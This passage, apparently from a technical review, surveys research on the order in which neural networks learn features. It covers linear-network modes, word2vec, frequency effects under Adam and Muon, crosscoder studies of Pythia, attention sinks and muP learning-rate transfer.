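A deep linear network with two weight matrices has output $UVx$. If the entries of the input $x$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, everything the network can learn is contained in one matrix, the average of $yx^\top$, where $y$ is the correct output. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value $\lambda$ measures how strongly the two vary together.

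If $U$ and $V$ start out aligned with these patterns, the modes don't affect each other. Each mode has one weight $u$ in the first matrix and one weight $v$ in the second, and adds $\frac12(\lambda - uv)^2$ to the loss. This is the two-weight model of a plateau again, with a target of $\lambda$ instead of 1. When both weights start equal, their product $\theta = uv$ follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\theta(\lambda - \theta), \qquad \theta(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1 + (\lambda/\theta_0 - 1)\,e^{-2\lambda t}},$$

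where $\theta_0$ is the starting value. The product reaches half its target at $t = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\ln(\lambda/\theta_0 - 1)$. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, credit this solution to a 2014 paper by Saxe and colleagues.

Suppose there are two modes, one four times as strong as the other. With a learning rate of 0.01 and starting weights of 0.01, the times are:

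| Mode | Steps to 10% of target | Steps to 50% | Steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 351 | 461 | 570 |
| $\lambda = 0.25$ | 1,125 | 1,565 | 2,004 |

By the time the network has learned 90% of the strong mode, it has learned less than 1% of the weak one, so the loss falls in two separate drops.

Merging the two matrices removes both this order and the plateau, because all modes then take the same time to get halfway to their targets.

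### Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to real text in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a vector. Training increases the dot product between the vectors of words that appear near each other and decreases it for randomly chosen pairs.

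They made two approximations. They replaced the loss with the first terms of its Taylor series around zero, and they weighted the word pairs so that every pair counts equally. They also used one embedding matrix $W$ where word2vec uses two. Training then amounts to making $WW^\top$ as close as possible to a fixed matrix with entries

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\frac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

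Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together in a short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. The entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. A rare pair and a common pair can have the same entry, so this model can be used to test whether features are learned in order of strength, with little interference from frequency.

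The model learns the eigenvectors of $M$ one at a time. An eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\lambda/s^2)$ to learn, where $s$ is the starting size of the embeddings in that direction. An embedding with 200 entries can represent at most 200 eigenvectors, so a small model learns only the features that a larger one learns first.

The researchers trained on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 entries per vector. The first three features corresponded to biography (names such as "Scott" and "Michael"), government and geography. By the hundredth feature, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme. Broad topics may come first because they include more words, which gives them larger eigenvalues. For example, a group of 500 words with a matrix entry of 0.5 for every pair would contribute an eigenvalue of 250,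 while a group of ten words with entries of 1.5 would contribute 15.

The theory predicts each feature's growth using only word counts and the training settings. Its predictions matched training closely, even in their constants, although the real runs used small batches and larger starting weights than the theory assumes. Ordinary word2vec learned similar features at similar times, with some mixing between them. It scored 68.0% on a standard analogy test, compared with 65.1% for the approximate version.

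Some relations, such as verb tense, are not learned in a single step. Karkada and colleagues subtracted one word's vector from the other's in verb pairs such as "went" and "going", and found that the differences were spread across a few dominant features, several of them connected with history or change over time, and many noisy ones. As the model learned more features, the relation first became clearer and later noisier.

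The topics-first order also doesn't hold for every language model. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that recurrent language models learned parts of speech before topics. One likely reason is that word2vec ignores the order of nearby words, while predicting the next word is much easier when the context shows whether a noun or a verb is likely. The theory could still hold for both kinds of model, but it would have to start from a different matrix of correlations for each.

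### Extensions to prediction and attention

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the two-layer theory to a simplified model of next-token prediction. The model normally learns the modes at different times, but reweighting the squared loss made it learn them all at once. The order therefore depends on the loss as well as the text.

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, worked out exactly how a single layer of linear attention learns to solve regression problems given in a prompt. If the inputs have variance $s$ in some direction, the model learns that direction in a time proportional to $1/s^2$, so doubling the variance makes learning about four times as fast. The proof assumes that the inputs and the regression problems share the same set of directions.

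They then examined attention-only transformers with one to four layers and softmax attention, using indirect measures such as the effective rank of the weight matrices (roughly, how many directions they use). These measures can show that the weights change in stages, but not what the model learns at each stage, so they don't test the predicted order.

### Frequent words first

As in the bigram model of Kunstner and Bach, frequency can determine the order even when the network has only one layer of weights. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with one weight $w_k$ for each word to be predicted. Each word has the same loss, $\frac12 w_k^2$, but contributes to the average in proportion to its frequency $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$,

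$$w_k(t) = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k(0).$$

With a learning rate of $\alpha = 1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most frequent word, the model learns that word in one step. A much larger rate would make training unstable for that word. Under Zipf's law, halving the error for the thousandth most frequent word at this rate takes about 690 steps. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, those ranked below a thousand would make up about a third of the text, so the total loss falls more slowly because rare words are learned slowly.

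Kunstner and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) trained on Wikipedia. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, whereas Adam made progress on all of them.

Another experiment tested whether frequency was the cause by creating the same imbalance in images of handwritten digits. It kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, marked by a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned almost nothing about the new classes, which made up half the data, while Adam learned both the new and the original classes. Both methods used the whole data set at every step, so gradient descent's failure wasn't caused by small batches missing the rare classes.

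Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD, which supports the same explanation. But uneven frequencies alone aren't enough to slow gradient descent. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, it learns each example separately and fits all the classes quickly. Kunstner and colleagues also say that other properties of data and architecture probably contribute to Adam's advantage.

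In Kunstner and Bach's later bigram theory, Adam's advantage over gradient descent depends on how fast word frequencies fall. They take the frequency of the $k$th most common word to be proportional to $1/k^a$. Zipf's law, where $a = 1$, is the worst case for gradient descent. When $a$ is greater than 1, a few common words dominate the loss, and gradient descent no longer needs more steps for a larger vocabulary. Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, then scales worse than gradient descent.

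The two theories also differ in that Kunstner and colleagues' explanation concerns the frequency of the token to be predicted, while in the bigram theory learning speed depends on the frequency of the current token. The difference matters for real models, because in Chang and colleagues' results only the predicted token's frequency was a good guide to learning time. Adam greatly reduces the delay for rare words, but the order of learning evidently still depends strongly on the predicted token's frequency.

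### Optimisers that change the order

Both of these orders are clearest under plain gradient descent, but many large language models are trained with Adam, and some now with Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update to approximately 1, so strong and weak modes get updates of about the same size.

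In a simplified version without momentum, every mode grows at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to go. This reverses the predicted order. In the two-mode example above, if each weight moves by 0.01 per step, the network learns 90% of the weak mode after 47 steps and 90% of the strong one after 94.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a related difference in an ordinary image network. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position also gave the answer. The network relied on the digit alone at first, and began using the pixel earlier with full Muon than with SGD. They also proved that gradient descent trains the heads of a linear-attention layer one after another, whereas simplified Muon trains them together.

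Noise can bring the order back, much as it may slow Adam down on retrieval tasks. When batches vary a lot, the sign of a small gradient is almost a coin toss, with a slight bias proportional to the true gradient, so on average the weight moves in proportion to the gradient again. Jacobs and Burkholz show that for large noise the modes of a two-layer linear network follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta}\,(\lambda - \theta),$$

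with time suitably rescaled. The learning time is then roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. A mode four times as strong takes about half as long, compared with less than a third as long in the table for gradient descent. Strong modes come first, but with less separation.

In their experiments, vision and language models trained with smaller batches also had representations with lower effective rank. This fits the theory but doesn't show when the models learned any particular feature. The batch size at which the order of feature learning would disappear in a large model is unknown.

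Muon also changes how class frequency affects the order of learning. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) analyses a one-layer model that stores associations and proves that Muon learns frequent and rare classes at balanced rates whatever their embeddings are, whereas Adam can leave large differences between them for some embeddings. It also reports that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam on real data. A "frequent first" order derived from gradient descent may therefore be weaker in a language model trained with Muon.

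### Following features through training

Researchers observe the order in which a model learns features directly by looking for them at different training checkpoints. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that becomes active for some recognisable property, such as a plural noun. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them.

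Separately trained dictionaries don't list features in the same order, so it is hard to follow one feature across checkpoints. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. If $a^t(x)$ is the model's vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^t\, a^t(x) + b\Big), \qquad a^t(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}^t f(x) + b^t,$$

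where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. All the checkpoints share the activations $f$, but each feature has its own direction at each checkpoint. A penalty on unused directions shrinks a feature's direction to almost nothing at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Researchers can therefore date a feature by the length of its direction.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each for their main results. Some features already existed in the random initial weights. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, after the models' outputs had come close to matching word and word-pair frequencies. Some of these formed abruptly and others gradually.

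In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences (induction features) and for wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order agrees with the two-layer copying mechanism, in which induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

The dates for induction features look late compared with Pythia's induction heads, which form at around step 1,000. The two aren't directly comparable, because a single head can copy many kinds of token, while one feature may cover only a narrow type of repetition. A crosscoder on one layer also misses whatever happens in other layers.

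Ge and colleagues also tested whether more complex features peak later in training. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate 100 random features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts), based on the passages that activated each feature most. The correlation between a feature's rating and the time of its peak was 0.309. This is unlikely to be chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Complex features may also be rarer in the training text, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of complexity from that of frequency.

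### From word pieces to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) focused on subject-verb agreement. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, at four checkpoints per model. Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and compared the size of this effect across checkpoints. The shares for some Pythia features were:

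| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features generally shifted from representing particular word pieces to representing grammatical classes. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages. These results support the idea that models learn simple features first, but the evidence is mainly qualitative because the researchers selected the ten most influential features at each checkpoint and interpreted them by hand.

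Prepositions are an awkward case because they are a small class of very common words, yet their feature mattered almost only at the end of training. This may be because the measure records when a feature affects verb agreement, and the model could have recognised prepositions long before it used them for agreement. The effect also passes through the model's own readout, which He and colleagues found can lag behind the internal vectors.

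In three Pythia models and OLMo-2 7B, He and colleagues applied a crosscoder to the readout weights themselves. In Pythia, broad word categories such as animal nouns became recognisable in the readout while it was reorganising, close to when most of the features Ge and colleagues found began to form.

### Broad features and narrow ones

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between checkpoints if the features' activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

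The number of new features per step fell about fortyfold over the first thousand steps. Features active across a wide range of tokens at step 1,000 were far more likely to survive to the end of training. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter survived, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The figures for the larger model were 38% and 0.4%.

This seems to support the idea that models learn common patterns first, but part of the difference may come from the method. A feature active on 0.5% of the sample, the minimum for inclusion, has only 100 active tokens to match. A few changes among those tokens can push the correlation below the threshold, and the feature then counts as dead.

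Stecher and colleagues also identified about 50 long-lived features in each model, defined as features stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present by step 1,000, partly because the definition excludes anything that appeared after step 40,000. Removing the smaller model's long-lived features raised its loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of broad but less persistent features. About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active at step 0, so a derivation that starts from zero weights would not capture their origin.

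### Which orders have been compared with dated features

| Predicted order | Best test on real text | Comparison with dated features in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlations first | Word2vec-like models, 10,000 words | None in these studies |
| Frequent items first | Loss by token frequency in GPT-2 Small | Indirect, from broad and narrow features in Pythia up to 410M |
| Simple patterns first | N-gram statistics in Pythia up to 12B | Direct but weak, from rated features in Pythia |

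The most precise of the three theories therefore has the least evidence from transformers. The theory based on complexity has the most, perhaps because researchers can rate a feature's complexity after finding it, whereas they have to calculate singular values from the training text beforehand.

The direct path is a product of two trained matrices, like the two-layer network, so it would be a good place to test order by strength as well as the bigram formula. Researchers could measure how quickly each mode of the word-pair correlations grows in it. If one mode is twice as strong as another, it should take about half as long to learn under the gradient-descent theory and about 70% as long under the noisy version of Muon. Under the noiseless version, the stronger mode should finish later.

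Such a test would have to allow for uneven word frequencies, which violate the theory's assumption about the inputs. To separate a mode's strength from word frequency, researchers could compare modes that involve equally common words. Ordinary initial weights might also blur the order in which the model learns modes, because normalisation gives the readout a sizeable gradient from the start. Researchers could use Pythia's early checkpoints to distinguish modes whose learning times differ by more than a factor of two, but only if the model learns them before step 512.

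## Attention that settles on the first token

In many heads of a trained language model, most tokens put most of their attention on the first token of the text, even when it carries no useful information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) derived how sinks grow in a one-layer transformer, then looked for the same pattern in models with billions of parameters.

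A sink token usually also has a much smaller value vector than other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. In all but the first and last layers, its residual-stream vector is usually much longer than those of other tokens. Most of that length comes from a few entries, called massive activations, which can be thousands of times the typical size. These entries make it hard to store a model's activations in a few bits each.

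A token's position matters more than which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Over 98% of the items produced massive activations in that position, but they rarely did so later in the text.

### A head that is useful only sometimes

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. Guo and colleagues designed a task, Bigram-Backcopy, in which this is a problem. Each sequence begins with a special start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. As in Bietti and colleagues' artificial text, most characters follow a fixed bigram table, but those after a few trigger characters don't. Here the triggers are "t", "e" and the space, and the character after a trigger repeats the one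 before it, so "a" then "t" leads to another "a".

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one head and one feed-forward block on this task. The feed-forward block learned the bigram table and the head learned to copy. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but did not affect the bigram predictions. Removing the feed-forward block's output made the bigram predictions nearly random, while copying stayed much better than chance.

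After the other 61 characters, the prediction is already correct without the head, and anything the head retrieved would disturb it. At these characters the head attended mostly to the start token, which had the smallest value vector. Guo and colleagues call the head active on triggers and dormant elsewhere.

### Why sinks and small value vectors reinforce each other

The proof starts at about step 200 of training, not at initialisation. By then the model has learned the bigrams and much of the copying, and the proof holds nearly everything fixed.

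| Part of the model | In the proof |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | Fixed, with perfect bigram predictions |
| Attention from triggers | Fixed, favouring the preceding character |
| Value vectors of ordinary characters | Fixed, each raising only its own character's logit |
| Attention logit $\alpha_v$ from non-trigger $v$ to the start token | Trained |
| Value vector $\beta$ of the start token | Trained |

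All other attention logits are zero. The proof also ignores the loss on triggers and assumes that every context contains the same number of each character.

Suppose a context has $M$ characters, of which $M_k$ are character $k$, and let $\xi_k$ be the size of that character's value vector. After a non-trigger $v$, the head adds

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_v}\beta_k + M_k \xi_k}{e^{\alpha_v} + M}$$

to the logit of character $k$. The feed-forward block's prediction is already right, so the loss is lowest when this addition is the same for every $k$ and the final softmax ignores it.

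First hold $\beta$ fixed, with all its entries equal. The start token is then harmless and all the error comes from the terms $M_k\xi_k$. A larger $\alpha_v$ dilutes them. For small errors, the loss is about half the variance of the head's additions, which is $\sigma_v^2 / 2(e^{\alpha_v}+M)^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of $M_k\xi_k$ under the correct next-character probabilities. Once $e^{\alpha_v}$ is large, gradient descent with infinitely small steps gives

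$$\dot\alpha_v \approx \pi_v\, \sigma_v^2\, e^{-2\alpha_v}, \qquad \alpha_v(t) \approx \tfrac12 \ln t + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi_v$ is the frequency of $v$. Ten times as much training adds about 1.15 to the logit and cuts the attention left over for other tokens to about a third.

Now hold the attention fixed instead, with the same $\alpha$ for every character, and train $\beta$. It converges to

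$$\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha} M_k \xi_k,$$

which exactly cancels what the head picks up from the other characters. The more attention the start token gets, the smaller this correction has to be. At 99% of the attention it is 99 times smaller than at 50%. What remains is the constant $c$, which for large $\alpha$ is just the average of $\beta$'s initial entries. If those were random, a vector of 64 entries all equal to $c$ is typically about an eighth as long as the original.

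So a harmless value vector makes it worthwhile to attend to the start token, and heavy attention shrinks the value vector. But each half of the argument holds the other fixed. Guo and colleagues also prove that when both train together, any common value of $\alpha$, even a small one, is optimal if $\beta$ matches it, so the theorem doesn't show that a strong sink must form. They note that real training on the task does tend to reach a large $\alpha$.

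The assumption of identical contexts may be the cause. If character counts vary, no fixed $\beta$ can cancel them in every context, but a larger $\alpha$ still dilutes them all. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) later gave some support to this explanation by proving that softmax transformers need sinks for a class of tasks in which the right computation depends on a trigger.

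In the full one-layer model, trained with Adam, the attention logit grew roughly logarithmically from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000. The start token's value vector shrank throughout. The loss was already close to its minimum by step 1,000, so it had little room to fall during much of the logit's growth.

### The feature that needed more layers

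Neither the one-layer model nor two-layer models developed a long residual vector at the start token. The smallest model that did had two full layers followed by another feed-forward block. When Guo and colleagues removed the output of its first layer, the start token's vector returned to a normal length, and the sink and small value vector in the next layer disappeared.

In three-layer models trained with Adam, the length of the vectors grew linearly with the number of training steps. With SGD, the attention sinks remained but the long vectors didn't appear.

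Guo and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. Because of normalisation, lengthening an already long vector barely changes what the next layer computes. In a simplified model, the gradient for the length $m$ at training step $t$ is at most of order $\ln t / (\sqrt{t}\, m^3)$. Under gradient descent, $m$ would then grow no faster than about $t^{1/8}$, ignoring logarithms. With Adam, the step size would stay steady even as the gradient shrank. In a simulation of this single equation, $m$ grew linearly with Adam and very little with SGD.

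The explanation seems incomplete, though. The gradient for the attention logits also shrinks, so the same argument would predict that the logits grow linearly, but they grew logarithmically for much of training.

In the other intervention, Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU attention, in which all the weights can be zero at once. As they had predicted, the one-layer model then developed neither a sink nor a small value vector. It still reached nearly the best possible loss on both parts of the task within 200 steps. In the three-layer model, the change also prevented long residual vectors.

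### Checks in Llama and OLMo

Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that behaves much like the one in their small model. It is dormant on Wikipedia text, where it attends mostly to the first token, but active on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero greatly increased the loss on code but hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret. Another head was more dormant on code, and a third switched on and off with no clear difference between the two sources.

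To follow sinks through training, they used checkpoints up to step 449,000 of OLMo-7B-0424, an updated version of the original OLMo. They fed in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and examined layer 24, where the first token and the first full stop both acted as sinks. Together these two tokens came to receive 90% to 100% of the attention, averaged over heads.

| Prediction | Derivation | Models trained on the task | OLMo-7B |
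|---|---|---|---|
| Attention logit on the sink grows as $\frac12 \ln t$ | Yes, for a fixed value vector | Yes, from step 1,000 to 10,000 | Roughly, from step 10,000 to 100,000 |
| The sink's value vector shrinks | Yes, for fixed attention | Yes | Yes |
| Different tokens give the sink nearly equal logits | Yes, as a resting point | Yes | Yes |
| The sink's residual vector lengthens linearly | Heuristic only | Only with three or more layers, softmax and Adam | Yes |

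The results were similar for 128 Wikipedia excerpts of eight tokens each. Guo and colleagues call the logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive. The nearly equal logits are more persuasive, because nobody had reported them before and there was no obvious reason to expect them. None of this shows when the sink first appears, since the proof begins after the head has learned its task. In OLMo, attention to the sinks rose quickly at the start of training, before the period that the logarithmic formula fits.

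The small model also fails to predict where the sink forms. OLMo has no start token, yet its first token becomes a sink even when the words are shuffled. When Guo and colleagues trained the one-layer model without a start token, its first token did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead.

Sun and colleagues' analysis of larger models fills this gap. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the models they studied, this map pushes almost any first token towards a particular direction, which an early feed-forward block then amplifies enormously. Normalisation turns the result into nearly the same vector every time, which later heads can easily learn to attend to.

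This may also explain why studies disagree about whether early layers have sinks. Xu found no sink heads in the first two layers of three models with about a billion parameters, including Pythia and OLMo, at any point in training, and argued that a theory of sinks should predict this. The one-layer derivation doesn't, because its sink forms in the model's first and only layer. But Guo and colleagues found many sinks in the first layer of Llama 3.1-8B. Llama's first token is always the same start token, which a head can recognise from its embedding. In OLMo, a head in the first layer would have to recognise that an arbitrary word came first.

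### Whether the residual vector keeps growing

Later measurements contradict linear growth as a general rule. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the sink's overall activation size in Pythia-410M rose, peaked and then declined. In their own 51-million-parameter model, the peak's height was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so four times the decay halves the peak. Without weight decay, they saw no peak within 40,000 steps. Sun and colleagues found similar effects in 7-billion-parameter models, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while training on twice as many tokens lowered it to 1,848.

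McClendon and colleagues do support Guo and colleagues on the role of Adam. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients that sustain the large activations were about a hundredth of the size needed to offset weight decay, but they were large enough after Adam's rescaling. McClendon and colleagues also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on a trillion tokens without Adam, and which did not develop the usual outliers. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that this model also had different normalisation and an extra embedding projection, so the change of optimiser may not fully explain the missing outliers.

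Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, offer a competing reason for the growth. If token $t$ gives the sink $s$ an attention weight $a_{ts}$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at that head's output for token $t$, then the gradient for the sink's value vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t .$$

A sink therefore receives gradients from nearly every later token. In the models measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalisation divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the length of the input vector, so a long vector reduces the concentrated gradient that reaches earlier layers.

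To test the idea, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients that pass through small value vectors. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to the average fell from about 40 to 5.6. The sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank considerably. The same happened in a control that left the value vectors unchanged and altered only their gradients. This counts against Guo and colleagues' heuristic as a full explanation, because in that heuristic the growth comes entirely from the gradient for the attention logits.

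### Models without sinks

Experiments support the prediction about softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models of up to a billion parameters don't develop sinks if they use sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently of the others.

A less drastic change is to add a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. This lets the model switch off a dormant head. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such gates eliminate sinks in a 1-billion-parameter model and in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gates cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Attention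 Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared models built on Pythia-410M's architecture and found that the gated version put much less attention on the first token at every stage of training.

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one respect at a time. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads with a strong sink.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
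| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate for each head, the same for all inputs | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| One gate per token, shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 |

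All seven models predicted text about equally well, with perplexities between 9.8 and 10.2. The gating results fit the active-dormant account closely. A gate that never changes can't help a head that is useful only on some tokens, and a shared gate can't switch off one head while leaving another on. The second and third rows show that sinks don't need massive activations. In Guo and colleagues' three-layer model, the later sink vanished along with the long vector, so that model is a poor guide to larger ones in this respect.

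The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists another theory, that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much information over many layers. This is compatible with dormant heads, which add almost nothing and so mix almost nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how sinks in image models might instead broadcast useful information to every position. Attention patterns alone can't distinguish broadcasting from dormancy, but a broadcasting sink needs a substantial value vector, and the sinks in Llama and OLMo have tiny ones.

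In the last row of the table, sinks became much rarer when the model was trained only on predictions with at least a thousand tokens of context. This is harder to explain, because heads should still be useless on some tokens in a long text. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. Guo and colleagues' equations allow another explanation. Character proportions vary less in long contexts, so a dormant head that spreads its attention evenly would add nearly the same vector each time, and the rest of the model could learn to cancel it. If so, the dormant heads in Sun and colleagues' long-context models should have nearly constant outputs that are not close to zero.

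## Learning-rate rules derived at initialisation

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a wider one, and testing several rates on a very large model costs too much. The Maximal Update Parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates to suit its width. Engineers who follow it can find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, a practice called learning-rate transfer. Theorists derived the rules by analysing the first few training steps, and no other analysis of that kind has had as much practical use.

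### Why the rate should fall with width

One output of a linear layer with $C$ inputs is $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. If every input is 1 or −1 and the weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{C}$, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so $y$ has a typical size of 1 whatever the width $C$.

The first update doesn't cancel in this way. On a single example, the gradient for $w_i$ is $x_i$ times a number that is the same for every weight in the sum. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate $\eta$, either with the sign of its input for every weight or against it for every weight. All $C$ changes therefore push the output the same way, and it moves by $\eta C$. For a model 16 times as wide, this gives:

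| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, same rate | Width 2,048, rate divided by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Typical initial weight | 0.088 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Change in a weight, relative to its size | 1.1% | 4.5% | 0.28% |
| Change in the output | 0.128 | 2.05 | 0.128 |

At the old rate, one step would change the wider layer's output by twice its original size. Dividing the rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.128.

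Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, put the argument in a form that researchers can check throughout training. For a layer $Y = WX$, they define the alignment of the weights with the inputs as $\alpha_W = \|WX\| / (\|W\|\,\|X\|)$, and the alignment of an update $\Delta W$ in the same way. Then

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W} \cdot \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} .$$

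Random weights have an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{C}$, while the first update has an alignment of 1 in the example above. If this stays true, the ratio of the updates' alignment to that of the random weights grows as $\sqrt{C}$, so the size of the updates relative to the weights must shrink as $1/\sqrt{C}$ to compensate. The initial weights also shrink as $1/\sqrt{C}$, so Adam's learning rate must fall as $1/C$.

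The rules differ for other parts of the model. An embedding is a lookup with no sum over the width, so its learning rate stays the same as the width grows. The readout starts with smaller weights than usual. Attention scores are $q \cdot k / d$ instead of $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d}$, because training makes queries and keys correlated. A single learning rate can't suit the whole network. If it stays fixed, the logits grow without bound as the width increases, and if it falls with the width, the embeddings hardly learn.

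### The first transfer tests

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the method of tuning a small model and copying its settings to a larger one. Microsoft researchers tested it with colleagues at OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *µTransfer* announcement. In a small image network, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 without muP, but stayed the same with it.

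For the largest test, the team searched for settings on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used them to train a GPT-3-style model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and its benchmark scores were comparable to those of a GPT-3 model twice its size.

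The paper reports flaws in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different position encoding, and the muP model needed higher numerical precision to avoid diverging. The result therefore shows that copied settings can work very well at this size, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from muP.

Several developers have since documented using muP variants. Kosson and colleagues list Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A, among others. The evidence is indirect for some other commercial models. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the transfer paper.

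### How long the premises hold

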